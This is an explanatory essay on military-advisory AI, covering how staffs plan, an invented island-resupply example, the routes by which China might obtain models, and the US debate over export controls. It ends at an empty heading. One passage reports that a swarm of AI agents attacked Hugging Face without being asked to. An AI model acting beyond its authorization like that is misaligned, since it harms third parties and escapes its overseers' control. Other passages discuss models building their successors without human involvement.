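# AI that advises on military strategy, and whether China should have access to it

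## What a military-advisory AI does and how a rival could get one

Military-advisory AI analyses a military or strategic situation and recommends what to do, while people make the decision and carry it out. Most current interest centres on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn patterns from very large bodies of text and can then read, summarise, write and answer questions on almost any subject. Companies build them mainly for civilian customers, but the same skills are useful in military work. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024), a survey of early defence uses, argues that nearly every civilian activity has a national security counterpart, so a model built for civilian use may serve national security after some adaptation.

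Because of that overlap, rival powers, above all the United States and China, are in dispute over the models. American companies make most of the frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date. China is a very large potential market for them, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are the opponent American planners most often prepare to face. Whether China should have access depends partly on what a model adds to military planning and how many ways there are to get one.

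### How a military staff plans

The commander of a large unit has a staff of officers who prepare decisions. The staff works out what the mission requires, then drafts several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission. It plays each option against the enemy's expected response, compares the results, and makes a recommendation. The commander then chooses.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, match AI techniques to each of these steps. The three are South Korean researchers, one of them at the defence ministry, and their paper presents a design based on public doctrine, with no trial of a finished system. They also describe a parallel process that armies call intelligence preparation of the battlefield. The staff marks out the area that matters, studies its terrain and weather, estimates where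 the enemy's forces are and what they can do, and ranks the enemy's likely courses of action. An error here can lead the staff to plan against the wrong enemy move, and that plan can fail even if they do everything else well.

### An invented example: resupplying an island

Suppose a state keeps 800 soldiers on a small island 200 kilometres from its nearest port. A hostile neighbour has begun to threaten ships nearby. The garrison has two weeks of supplies left, and headquarters orders the regional commander to deliver 200 tonnes more within ten days.

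Mission analysis starts from the written order. These orders follow a fixed layout (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal), which suits a language model well. The model could identify the stated task (200 tonnes in ten days) and its purpose (to let the garrison hold out). It could also propose unstated tasks, such as clearing a landing place and protecting the ships on the return trip, and list constraints, such as a ban on firing first. It needs the order, the intentions of the next two commanders up the chain, and current intelligence. Park and colleagues ask for more precision at this step than at any other, because misreading the mission undermines every option that follows.

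The staff's intelligence picture requires sea charts, tide tables, weather forecasts, the neighbour's doctrine, and reports from radars, satellites and patrol ships. Much of this is not text, so a language model would be one of several components. In the South Korean design, image-recognition software handles pictures and video, language software handles speech and documents, other networks handle streams of sensor readings, and a further step combines the results. A language model could read the neighbour's manuals and suggest where its missile boats usually wait. The design's map sensibly shows observed enemy units in solid lines and inferred ones in dashed lines, so that a commander can tell sightings from guesses like these.

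The staff then drafts courses of action, which might include one escorted convoy carrying the full 200 tonnes, ten night runs by small fast craft carrying 30 tonnes each, or an airdrop. To draft these, a model needs data on which ships, aircraft, crews and fuel are available. If the air force can spare twelve flights of 10 tonnes, the airdrop delivers at most 120 tonnes and can't meet the need alone, though it might still carry medicine. Park and colleagues argue that present-day AI can generate all possible options once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. That condition is demanding because collecting those data is a large part of a staff's work.

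Ship loading and route-finding are jobs for older optimisation software. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant at length about possible uses and then assessed its answers. In logistics, they found language models suited to analysing text, answering questions and writing documentation, but doubted that the models improve on existing inventory tools. A planning system would therefore have a language model pass these calculations to other programs and explain the results.

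The staff then plays each option against the enemy, because the enemy's response can change which option is best. Say the convoy has a 60 per cent chance of getting through. Each night run has an 85 per cent chance, and seven of the ten must succeed to land at least 200 tonnes. If the runs are independent, the chance of landing that much is about 95 per cent, and the small craft look far better than the convoy. But the neighbour will notice. If it moves its patrols after the second night, so that each of the remaining eight runs has only a 50 per cent chance, the chance of landing 200 tonnes drops to about 30 per cent and the convoy becomes the better option.

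A language model could play the neighbour's commander here and propose the shift in patrols, or another reply that the staff had overlooked. Johansson and Riihonen see some value in this, because real opponents do not always behave logically and an unpredictable model can produce scenarios that people would not. They want human operators to control the model, since it also produces false and nonsensical statements. Trustworthy percentages have to come from a simulation, exercises or experience at sea, because a language model can write "85 per cent" as fluently as "50 per cent", whether or not the evidence supports it.

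Park and colleagues propose comparing the options by their probability of success, their expected losses, and how far the staff can rely on each estimate. A model could set the options side by side, write the briefing, and turn the chosen option into a formatted order. The design also requires the model to explain at which phase each option gains or loses its advantage, so that the commander can challenge the result. The commander may still reject the top-ranked option. For instance, a sunken convoy could start a war, and it is for the commander and the government to judge how much risk of war 200 tonnes of supplies are worth. Only trials can show how well any existing model performs these tasks.

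### Advice, weapons and hacking tools

Arguments about "military AI" often fail to distinguish between systems that do different things. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Target-recognition software finds and labels objects in sensor data. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study-group report, gives the example of Project Maven, a US programme begun in 2017 that applied neural networks to surveillance data to recognise and classify targets. Hacking tools find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the island case, the advisory model would recommend which night to sail, while recognition software would spot a missile boat in a satellite picture, an autonomous drone might attack it, and a hacking tool might blind the radar that guides it.

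In practice, giving military advice overlaps with other uses of AI. Park and colleagues cite reports that Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, is used inside the Maven Smart System to help analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. A ranked list of targets is advice, but it may need only one person's approval to become a strike. Access is also hard to regulate because the same general model can draft a staff briefing and write computer code. A government that withholds a model because of its hacking ability also withholds its planning ability, and a government that releases it for business use releases both.

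### Operational planning and grand strategy

The island plan is an operational problem, with a fixed task, a deadline, a map and a list of forces. Grand strategy is the use of all of a state's means, including diplomacy, economic pressure and alliances, to reach its long-term aims. At that level the government would ask whether to hold the island at all, whether an ally would escort the ships, whether trade sanctions would make the neighbour back down, and what to offer in a negotiation.

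Park and colleagues leave strategy out of their design because it involves diplomacy and politics. A language model can still summarise a rival's speeches, argue the case for several policies, or play a foreign leader in an exercise. But its advice on strategy is harder to check than its advice on a convoy plan, which a staff can test in a simulation of ships and missiles. Nobody has an equally good simulation of how an ally's parliament will vote, and the evidence on whether the advice was sound may arrive years later, if at all. The term military-advisory AI covers both kinds of advice, and a claim about a model's skill at one may not hold for the other.

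### Five routes to the ability

A rival state that wants such a model has five main ways to get one.

- Hosted access: its people use a foreign model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), while the provider keeps the weights, which are the numbers that the model learned in training. The provider can close the account, provided that it finds out who is behind it.
- Obtaining the weights: an insider or a hacker copies them, or their owner sells them. Whoever holds the weights can run and modify the model without its maker.
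- Distillation: the rival puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Part of the stronger model's ability carries over.
- Buying or renting compute: the rival acquires specialised chips, or rents time on them in someone else's data centre, and trains a model of its own. US chip rules aim mainly at this route.
- Building on open-weight models: the rival downloads a model whose weights the developer has published for anyone to use, and adapts it with its own military documents.

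The routes differ in cost and security. A staff that plans through hosted access must send details such as sailing dates to another organisation's computers. Johansson and Riihonen, writing for a NATO audience, already consider operations security a severe concern with commercial cloud services, and a PLA staff using an American service would have far more reason to worry. The other four routes can put the model on machines that the rival controls. Training from scratch is the expensive route. It requires skilled people, computing power and good data, and Mishra and colleagues judge the total cost prohibitive for smaller states, though China is not a small state. The routes also depend on one another. Distillation needs answers from the stronger model, often obtained through hosted accounts, and even a stolen or downloaded model needs chips to run on.

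### What an export control is

An export control is a government rule that restricts what people may send or disclose to foreigners. The main American rules for civilian goods with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Under the statute behind these rules, an item is "dual-use" if it has civilian applications as well as military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones.

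A licence is the government's permission for an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. Relatively few dual-use exports need one, according to BIS. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. An exporter classifies the item first, then checks for general prohibitions and for controls on the destination. Two other terms come up often in disputes over China. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without making a general rule.

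Export in this body of law covers more than shipping goods. BIS's *Export* (2016), the section of the EAR that defines the word, includes the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The statute's definition of technology, also in the govinfo text, includes the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so knowledge itself can be controlled. Stanford's *Deemed Export* (2021) explains that a release can happen when a foreigner reads a blueprint, hears an explanation, or learns a technique under an expert's guidance. An engineer who memorises a design in California, for example, can take it home without carrying anything through customs. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* says the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

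The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, or to Canada if the engineer has since become a Canadian citizen. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists exceptions for US citizens, US permanent residents, people with protected status such as refugees, and fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

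How these rules apply to an AI model is less clear. The definition of export covers technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but its deemed-export clause expressly excludes object code, the form a machine runs. The definition doesn't mention model weights or a hosted chatbot's answers. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US issued an order on Anthropic's models.

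### Four positions on access

Opponents of Chinese access argue that a strong model would help the PLA plan faster and better, so the United States and its allies should keep such models, and the means of making them, from China. Supporters of sales argue that trade earns money and keeps Chinese users dependent on American technology, and that a ban pushes China to build its own. A third group thinks the model matters less than the judgement of the officers who use it and the data they give it, so access alone would change little. A fourth group fears that the models could rush or distort decisions in a crisis, endangering both countries, and wants Washington and Beijing to agree on common limits on how their armed forces use them.

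## The case for denying China access

Supporters of denial expect later models to outthink a good general, and they want democracies to have those models first. They do not claim that today's models can do this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the best-known version of the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic and two witnesses before the US Senate have made related arguments for tighter controls.

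### Why advice might matter so much

Better planning changes what every boat already in service can achieve, whereas buying a missile boat adds only one to the fleet. In the island example, a staff that foresaw the neighbour's shift in patrols could have doubled its chance of success by sending the convoy instead, with no extra ships. The neighbour also spoiled the night runs without buying anything.

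A state with more ships and factories has more to gain from AI that advises on military strategy. Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times America's, and that China may be far better placed to use powerful AI for military mobilisation. The PLA's leaders have complained for years about their officers' command skills, so good advice might help the PLA more than it would help other militaries. Trials of existing models can partly show how much a model improves a plan.

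A good general takes decades to train and serves one headquarters at a time, whereas a model can serve many at once. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or in teams. A state could give one to every brigade and use hundreds more to play the enemy. Software is already easy to copy, but the number of copies a state can run depends on its chips, which is one reason supporters of denial care about chips as much as models. Copies also share faults, so a model that misjudged the enemy would mislead every brigade at once.

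Advice is harder to observe than weapons. A satellite can photograph aircraft at a new airfield, but an order looks the same whether an officer or a model drafted it. The other side may notice only that its enemy keeps making good decisions. If so, a government that waits for proof of military use will act too late, and a promise not to use such models will be difficult to check. The secrecy has limits, because armies have to buy the software and train people to use it, and outsiders can find traces of both.

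Finally, AI helps to build AI. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In January Amodei thought that one generation of models might build the next without human help within a year or two. The country with the best model would then improve its AI fastest, and a lead of months could grow until nobody could catch up.

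That "runaway advantage" is a forecast, and no such advantage has appeared so far. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones in late 2026, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Supporters of denying access reply that Chinese companies stay close by copying American models and obtaining American chips, and that both can be stopped.

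### The "virtual Bismarck"

Amodei asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, who appear around 2027 and think ten times as fast as we do. One of his fears is that an existing state will own this country and use it to seize power. He names four tools such a state would have: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". Bismarck was the Prussian statesman who united Germany through three short wars while using diplomacy to keep other powers from joining against him.

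The adviser would decide how best to use the other three tools and would probably devise more. Amodei expects powerful AI to make diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic policy substantially more effective. He writes that if one country's armed forces controlled all of this and no other country had an equivalent, the others would be "outsmarted at every turn", like mice in a war with humans.

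The comparison holds only if nobody else has an equivalent. A rival whose models trail by half a year is in a different position from a mouse, and no past case can settle whether a lead of one or two years would amount to a monopoly. Amodei also allows, in his definition of powerful AI, that the physical world may slow it down. Ships still need days to reach an island, and factories need months to replace lost missiles. He says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty, or even likelihood.

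He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, because China is second in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. His main remedy is to refuse to sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to China. China is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and he thinks the decisive period will probably fall within those years.

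### Nuclear weapons and countermeasures

Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect the major powers from an enemy with powerful AI. Many people would object that a government facing defeat by an army of drones could threaten a nuclear strike, however good its enemy's advice was. But he thinks powerful AI might find ways to locate and destroy missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also be too gradual to justify a nuclear response at any point. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

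None of these possibilities has been demonstrated. Finding a submarine, for example, depends on what sensors can detect through seawater as well as on how well a model interprets the signals. And if a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear power, China also has reason to fear an American lead. In *The Race to What?*, a newsletter essay on Amodei's case, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

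Other critics expect countermeasures. Drones can fight drones, cyberdefence may improve along with cyberattack, and people may learn to resist propaganda. Amodei replies that such defences would work only with comparably powerful AI behind them, so they would depend on a balance of power in AI. He doubts that the balance would last, because the side that was ahead could use its models to build better ones and extend its lead.

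A Chinese strategist could fully accept that reply and conclude that China needs the same models. Amodei argues that two equal powers would be worse than one dominant power because each autocracy could still repress its own people beyond any hope of resistance, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That worry is serious, but it concerns surveillance and propaganda and gives no separate reason to fear good military advice.

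### The same adviser in a democracy

Amodei supports strategic AI for democracies. He writes that they should have the best strategies for defending themselves, and gives this as the reason Anthropic supplies AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies. But he ranks the democracies that lead in AI second on his list of worries, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. A government that wants to turn its army on its citizens now needs many people to obey, but with powerful AI it might need only a handful.

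He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He finds it harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons and strategic advice, since both have legitimate uses in defence. He asks for close scrutiny of these, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

If, as he concedes, some governments can legitimately use the adviser, the case for denying it to China then depends on a judgement about the Chinese government and how far its intentions differ from those of a democracy with the same tool.

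### From the essay to policy

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens chip controls and disrupts large-scale distillation, and democracies secure a lead that the company thinks could reach 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington does neither, Chinese firms catch up or overtake, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. The company estimated that the American lead in May was "at least several months", so its preferred future requires that lead to grow.

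The paper's military argument is that a government that controls a new AI model could field its new abilities in targeting, swarm coordination or finding software flaws within weeks. Anthropic says the PLA already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support hacking. The paper also cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that autonomously finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it. These examples involve weapons and hacking. Armies would probably adopt strategic advice from AI more slowly, because their staff have to learn when to trust it, and nobody has yet shown an army doing that in weeks.

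Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified on 2 December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools that make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. China has more spare electricity and a larger industrial base, and produces far more science and engineering graduates. In his view it meaningfully lags only in computing power. He said the chip controls of October 2022 had held China back. The Commerce Department had justified those controls partly by what AI could do for military planning. He urged the government to block sales to China of chips with performance close to that of Nvidia's Blackwell series.

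A ban on civilian sales makes sense only if civilian technology reaches the armed forces. Chhabra told the Senate that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published as *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argued that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. He also argued that cloud companies already serving the security services will offer them AI as well. If he is right, a licence for civilian use only would give little protection. At least part of this claim can be checked against PLA purchasing records.

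In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026) warned senators on 11 June of "personalized warfare". Feith is a former State Department and National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He cited Israel's first-night strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025, and Ukraine's launch of autonomous drones against aircraft deep inside Russia. These examples show how precisely a modern force can find and hit a target, but they don't show a model giving good advice about whether to start a war or how to end one, so they support only part of the case for denying China access.

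Feith's evidence on computing power is more direct. He cited an estimate that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for the Chinese company Huawei. He also listed ways around the controls, including smuggling, renting chips over the internet and distillation, and backed six bills that would, among other things, close them. He disputed the objection that controls drive China to build its own industry, arguing that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls, and had sought self-reliance long before the chip rules.

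Feith sees the smuggling as a sign that the controls hurt China. But by the estimate he used, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025. The controls evidently made chips scarce, but China could still get them, so supporters of denial need to show that better enforcement would stop most of the smuggling.

### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic has money at stake in this argument. US government agencies buy its models, and Chinese developers compete with it for customers worldwide. Chhabra asked the government to bring all the leading American AI companies' products into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would mean more business for his employer. Measures against distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in its models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while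 its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and argues that such companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

Anthropic also gives up some revenue for its position, since it refuses to serve firms majority-owned by Chinese companies. Feith, who is outside the AI industry, makes much the same case about chips. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims about Chinese capabilities against other people's figures, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong.

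### A lead as room to slow down

In September 2026 a different reason for wanting a lead became prominent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits agreed among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

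China's position limits how far democracies can slow AI development for safety by themselves. Amodei argues that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. If American companies were eight months ahead and spent five months on extra testing, they would have a three-month lead left. By this reasoning, each month that export controls add to the lead is another month available for safety. He therefore asked for restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

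Anthropic had similarly argued in May that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It added that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of the previous year.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wanted Washington to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop models from building their successors without human involvement, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (La Nación, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). The blogger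 Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also asked for three of the bills Feith had backed, and that he judged the American lead big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

According to Freedom Bunker's account of the November essay, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead of that size can cover a six-week delay or a 90-day wait, but not the year or two that he hoped in September to gain. Gaining that much time would require a larger lead or a slowdown in China too.

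But the subtraction may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese companies would keep their speed if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies move faster because they train on American models' answers, reuse methods that American companies have proved, and benefit from leaked ideas. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so five months of extra testing might shorten the lead by much less than five months. The estimate also supports the case for denial. If the United States could cut off this help completely, its lead would reach the lower end of Anthropic's 12 to 24 months.

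### How large a lead would be enough?

Opponents of slowing down also base their argument on the US lead. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei wants to build up a lead and use some of it for safety work, but these opponents would not give up any of it.

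Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody has said how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would make the country more comfortable with slowing down. She asked them, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and none had a clear answer. She writes that, in practice, the answer seems to be that a bigger lead is always better.

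Qian thinks the problem is largely psychological. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind, yet people keep finding other signs that China is about to win. They cite its electricity supply, which can't make up for missing chips, or the scientists who return from America. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If each sign makes people feel they need a bigger lead, they can always argue against regulation by saying "get ahead first".

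Her objection is compatible with the claim that a lead gives room to slow down, but it shows that the argument doesn't specify how large a lead is enough. Anthropic's target is 12 to 24 months, but the company hasn't said that slowing should begin once the United States reaches it. Amodei's six-week delay shows that he thinks the present lead allows some delay, but not how much more it would allow. A usable answer would specify how to measure the lead, how many months it should be, and how long a delay those months should allow.

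Choosing how to measure the lead is itself difficult. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, and how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, logistics and alliances also decide wars. Published estimates of the gap mostly come from general tests of AI models. A country could be six months ahead on those tests and have no advantage, or a much larger one, at planning a blockade.

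## The case for selling to China

Supporters of sales judge the American lead by market share. David Sacks has said that if American technology makes up "80% of global compute" in five years, "that's winning". Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, which rents out computing power, quotes him with approval in *How we win* (2026). Glueck thinks scale will decide the contest because American chips and models are only months ahead, many customers will settle for AI that is "good enough", and whoever signs up those customers first will be hard to displace.

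Supporters of selling to China argue that sales would bring in revenue, that export controls could speed up Chinese chipmaking, and that Washington could later put pressure on a dependent customer. They also argue that the PLA will get what it needs anyway. Few supporters want to sell everything. Glueck, for example, would keep the most advanced capabilities from adversaries' armed forces and intelligence services.

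### Controls and Chinese chipmaking

The best evidence that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking comes from Chan (2026), who supports selective controls. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan told a House committee that China's chip programme is decades old, but that American restrictions on Huawei and then the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 "kicked" it "into high gear". Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips held nearly 41 per cent.

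Market share can mislead, though. If Chinese companies buy 90 American chips and 10 Chinese ones, and controls then cut the American supply to 15, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 40 per cent even though sales of Chinese chips haven't changed. Production figures are better evidence. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, which opposes all sales of advanced AI chips to China, cites estimates that Huawei made about 500,000 AI chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Chan reports a target of 750,000 for Huawei's newest model alone in 2026. Output has grown, but nobody can say how much of the growth would have happened without the controls.

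American limits on AI chips also help Chinese chipmakers by sending customers to Huawei, but the limits on chipmaking machines restrict how many chips China can make. Chan considers manufacturing capacity China's main bottleneck for now, and concludes that the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Feith, in his Hudson Institute testimony, said that China's best chips are falling further behind America's, largely because of the controls. Both could be right, since China can make more chips every year while the gap in quality widens.

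### Revenue for American research

Frank Francone, a California attorney who writes about AI, makes the financial argument in The Fulcrum's *Overbroad AI Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race*. He cites an estimate that a ban costs Nvidia $10 billion to $15 billion a year in sales of one older chip, the H200. He argues that less revenue means less research and smaller production runs, and that the ban leaves the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

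The lost sales look small beside demand elsewhere. They equal about 2 per cent of the $650 billion that, by Chan's figures, four American technology companies plan to invest this year. At Francone's price of about $40,000 a chip, they also amount to 250,000 to 375,000 H200s a year for China. Even if an H200 were no better than Huawei's newest chip, that would equal a third to a half of Huawei's 2026 target for that chip. Francone believes the H200 is six times as powerful as the best chip available in China, which would make the addition far larger. So if the sales are big enough to matter to Nvidia, they would also add a great deal to China's computing power.

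### What the PLA would gain

In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that China's military isn't interested in his company's products. Bresnick disagrees, citing the military's purchasing requests for American-designed chips. He also cites the nominee to lead the National Security Agency, who told Congress that China's military is "aggressively" seeking such chips.

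The claim that the PLA will get its chips anyway is harder to dismiss. An army needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry, and if smugglers get as many chips past the controls as Feith estimates, the controls are unlikely to stop a buyer with state backing. Bresnick himself calls controls a delaying tactic and accepts that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, don't necessarily require advanced chips.

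The PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any. It already seeks models from DeepSeek, which trains them on American hardware, as Bresnick notes. An AI adviser on military strategy would probably reach the PLA the same way, so its quality would depend on the computing power available to China's whole AI industry. Export controls have made that computing power scarcer.

### Leverage from chips, rented compute and hosted models

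Dependence can give a supplier power. Bresnick writes that Washington softened its technology policy towards China after Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronic parts. Factories use up these metals continually, so they soon suffer if deliveries stop. Selling American technology to China may give Washington similar power, depending on the technology.

A chip keeps working for years after delivery. If the seller refuses further orders, the buyer's equipment will gradually fall behind, but this would make little difference in a crisis lasting a few weeks. Chinese officials have reportedly told AI companies to use Chinese chips for running finished models, while they consider allowing H200s for advanced research. A company could therefore train an AI military adviser on American chips and run it on Chinese ones, and the adviser would keep working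 after a later ban.

American Compass wants the law to require advanced chips to verify their location. This would help catch smugglers, but it wouldn't disable the chips they smuggle. O'Bagy, writing for the technology industry association TechNet, objects that tracking would raise costs and create privacy and security problems. Tracking might also put buyers off. American Compass cites a 2025 report that Beijing told companies to halt Nvidia orders because of security concerns.

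Renting out chips gives the seller more control than selling them, because the chips stay in the provider's data centre. Chinese companies may legally rent chips even inside the United States, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The effect of a cut-off depends on its timing. If a model takes 90 days to train and the provider ends the contract on day 60, a third of the training remains undone. By day 91, the customer may have copied the finished weights to its own machines. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that export controls don't clearly cover chips rented remotely, so Washington may also need the provider's cooperation.

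Hosted access is the easiest kind to withdraw. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). A customer who loses access keeps only the answers already saved, although a large enough collection could be used to train another model through distillation.

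Yet Washington could put little pressure on China at present by cutting off access to American models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Beijing has approved no American models and that American companies officially don't serve Chinese users. Many Chinese researchers reach the models through foreign intermediaries, but the authorities have recently told them to uninstall Anthropic's. Chinese institutions therefore have little reason to rely on the product that Washington can cut off fastest. Open sales might change that, but only if Beijing approved the models.

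### Buying while building

Opponents of sales reply that Beijing buys American technology while it builds substitutes. Bresnick reports that Beijing has told data centres to get more than half their chips, and chip factories half their tools, from Chinese producers. Meanwhile, companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in other countries. Bresnick expects China to keep subsidising its own industry whether or not sales are allowed, because it knows that Washington could cut off its supply at any time.

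American Compass finds the same pattern in earlier industries, including solar panels and telecommunications. Western companies hoped that a foothold in China would make their technology the standard there, but they transferred their know-how and lost their lead to Chinese rivals. The comparison is imperfect because a finished chip reveals much less about how to make it than a factory does, so these cases count more strongly against selling chipmaking machines than against selling chips.

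The sellers' best answer is that exports can slow China's progress toward self-reliance. Beijing may want self-reliance, but it needs quotas because Chinese companies prefer better chips. Francone argues that a company able to buy an H200 has less reason to buy an inferior Chinese chip, so Chinese chipmakers lose the revenue and scale they need to improve. Nvidia may also benefit from engineers' habit of writing programs for its CUDA software, but that advantage is shrinking. Chan notes that Huawei's newest chips are more compatible with CUDA, which makes switching easier.

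Much therefore depends on whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American sales take no business from Huawei and give China more computing power. Bresnick says China can't make enough good chips to meet its needs, and Chan also thinks manufacturing is the main limit. This favours the opponents of sales for now. Sales could still hurt Chinese chipmakers later by discouraging investment in new factories, but the quotas protect part of their market.

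Orders and investment figures could show better than either side's predictions whether selling American chips to China holds back its chipmakers. Washington banned Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, in April 2025 and reversed the decision a few months later. Supporters of sales would have a strong case if orders for Huawei's chips and spending on Chinese factories slowed when American chips became available, while opponents would if both kept rising even as companies bought American chips. Beijing has made this difficult to test by discouraging purchases, first of the H20 and then of the H200 after Washington allowed limited exports. This suggests that Beijing, too, thinks American sales would hurt its chipmakers, but it also means that Beijing can refuse to become dependent on American chips.

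A second test is whether Chinese companies can train leading models without American chips. In 2025, American Compass found that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had allegedly been trained on Chinese chips. Bresnick has since reported another, from Zhipu AI. If the number of such models rises quickly even where American chips are on sale, the sales are not creating dependence.

Neither Glueck nor Francone cites a case in which a threat to withhold AI technology changed Beijing's behaviour, which would be the most persuasive evidence of leverage. The policy also has a built-in difficulty, because a customer relies on a supplier that it expects to keep delivering, but the supplier has leverage only if it is willing to stop. A middle path between deals with Beijing and strict enforcement, which Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes as the most likely American policy, would hardly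 reassure a Chinese buyer.

### Allies and third countries

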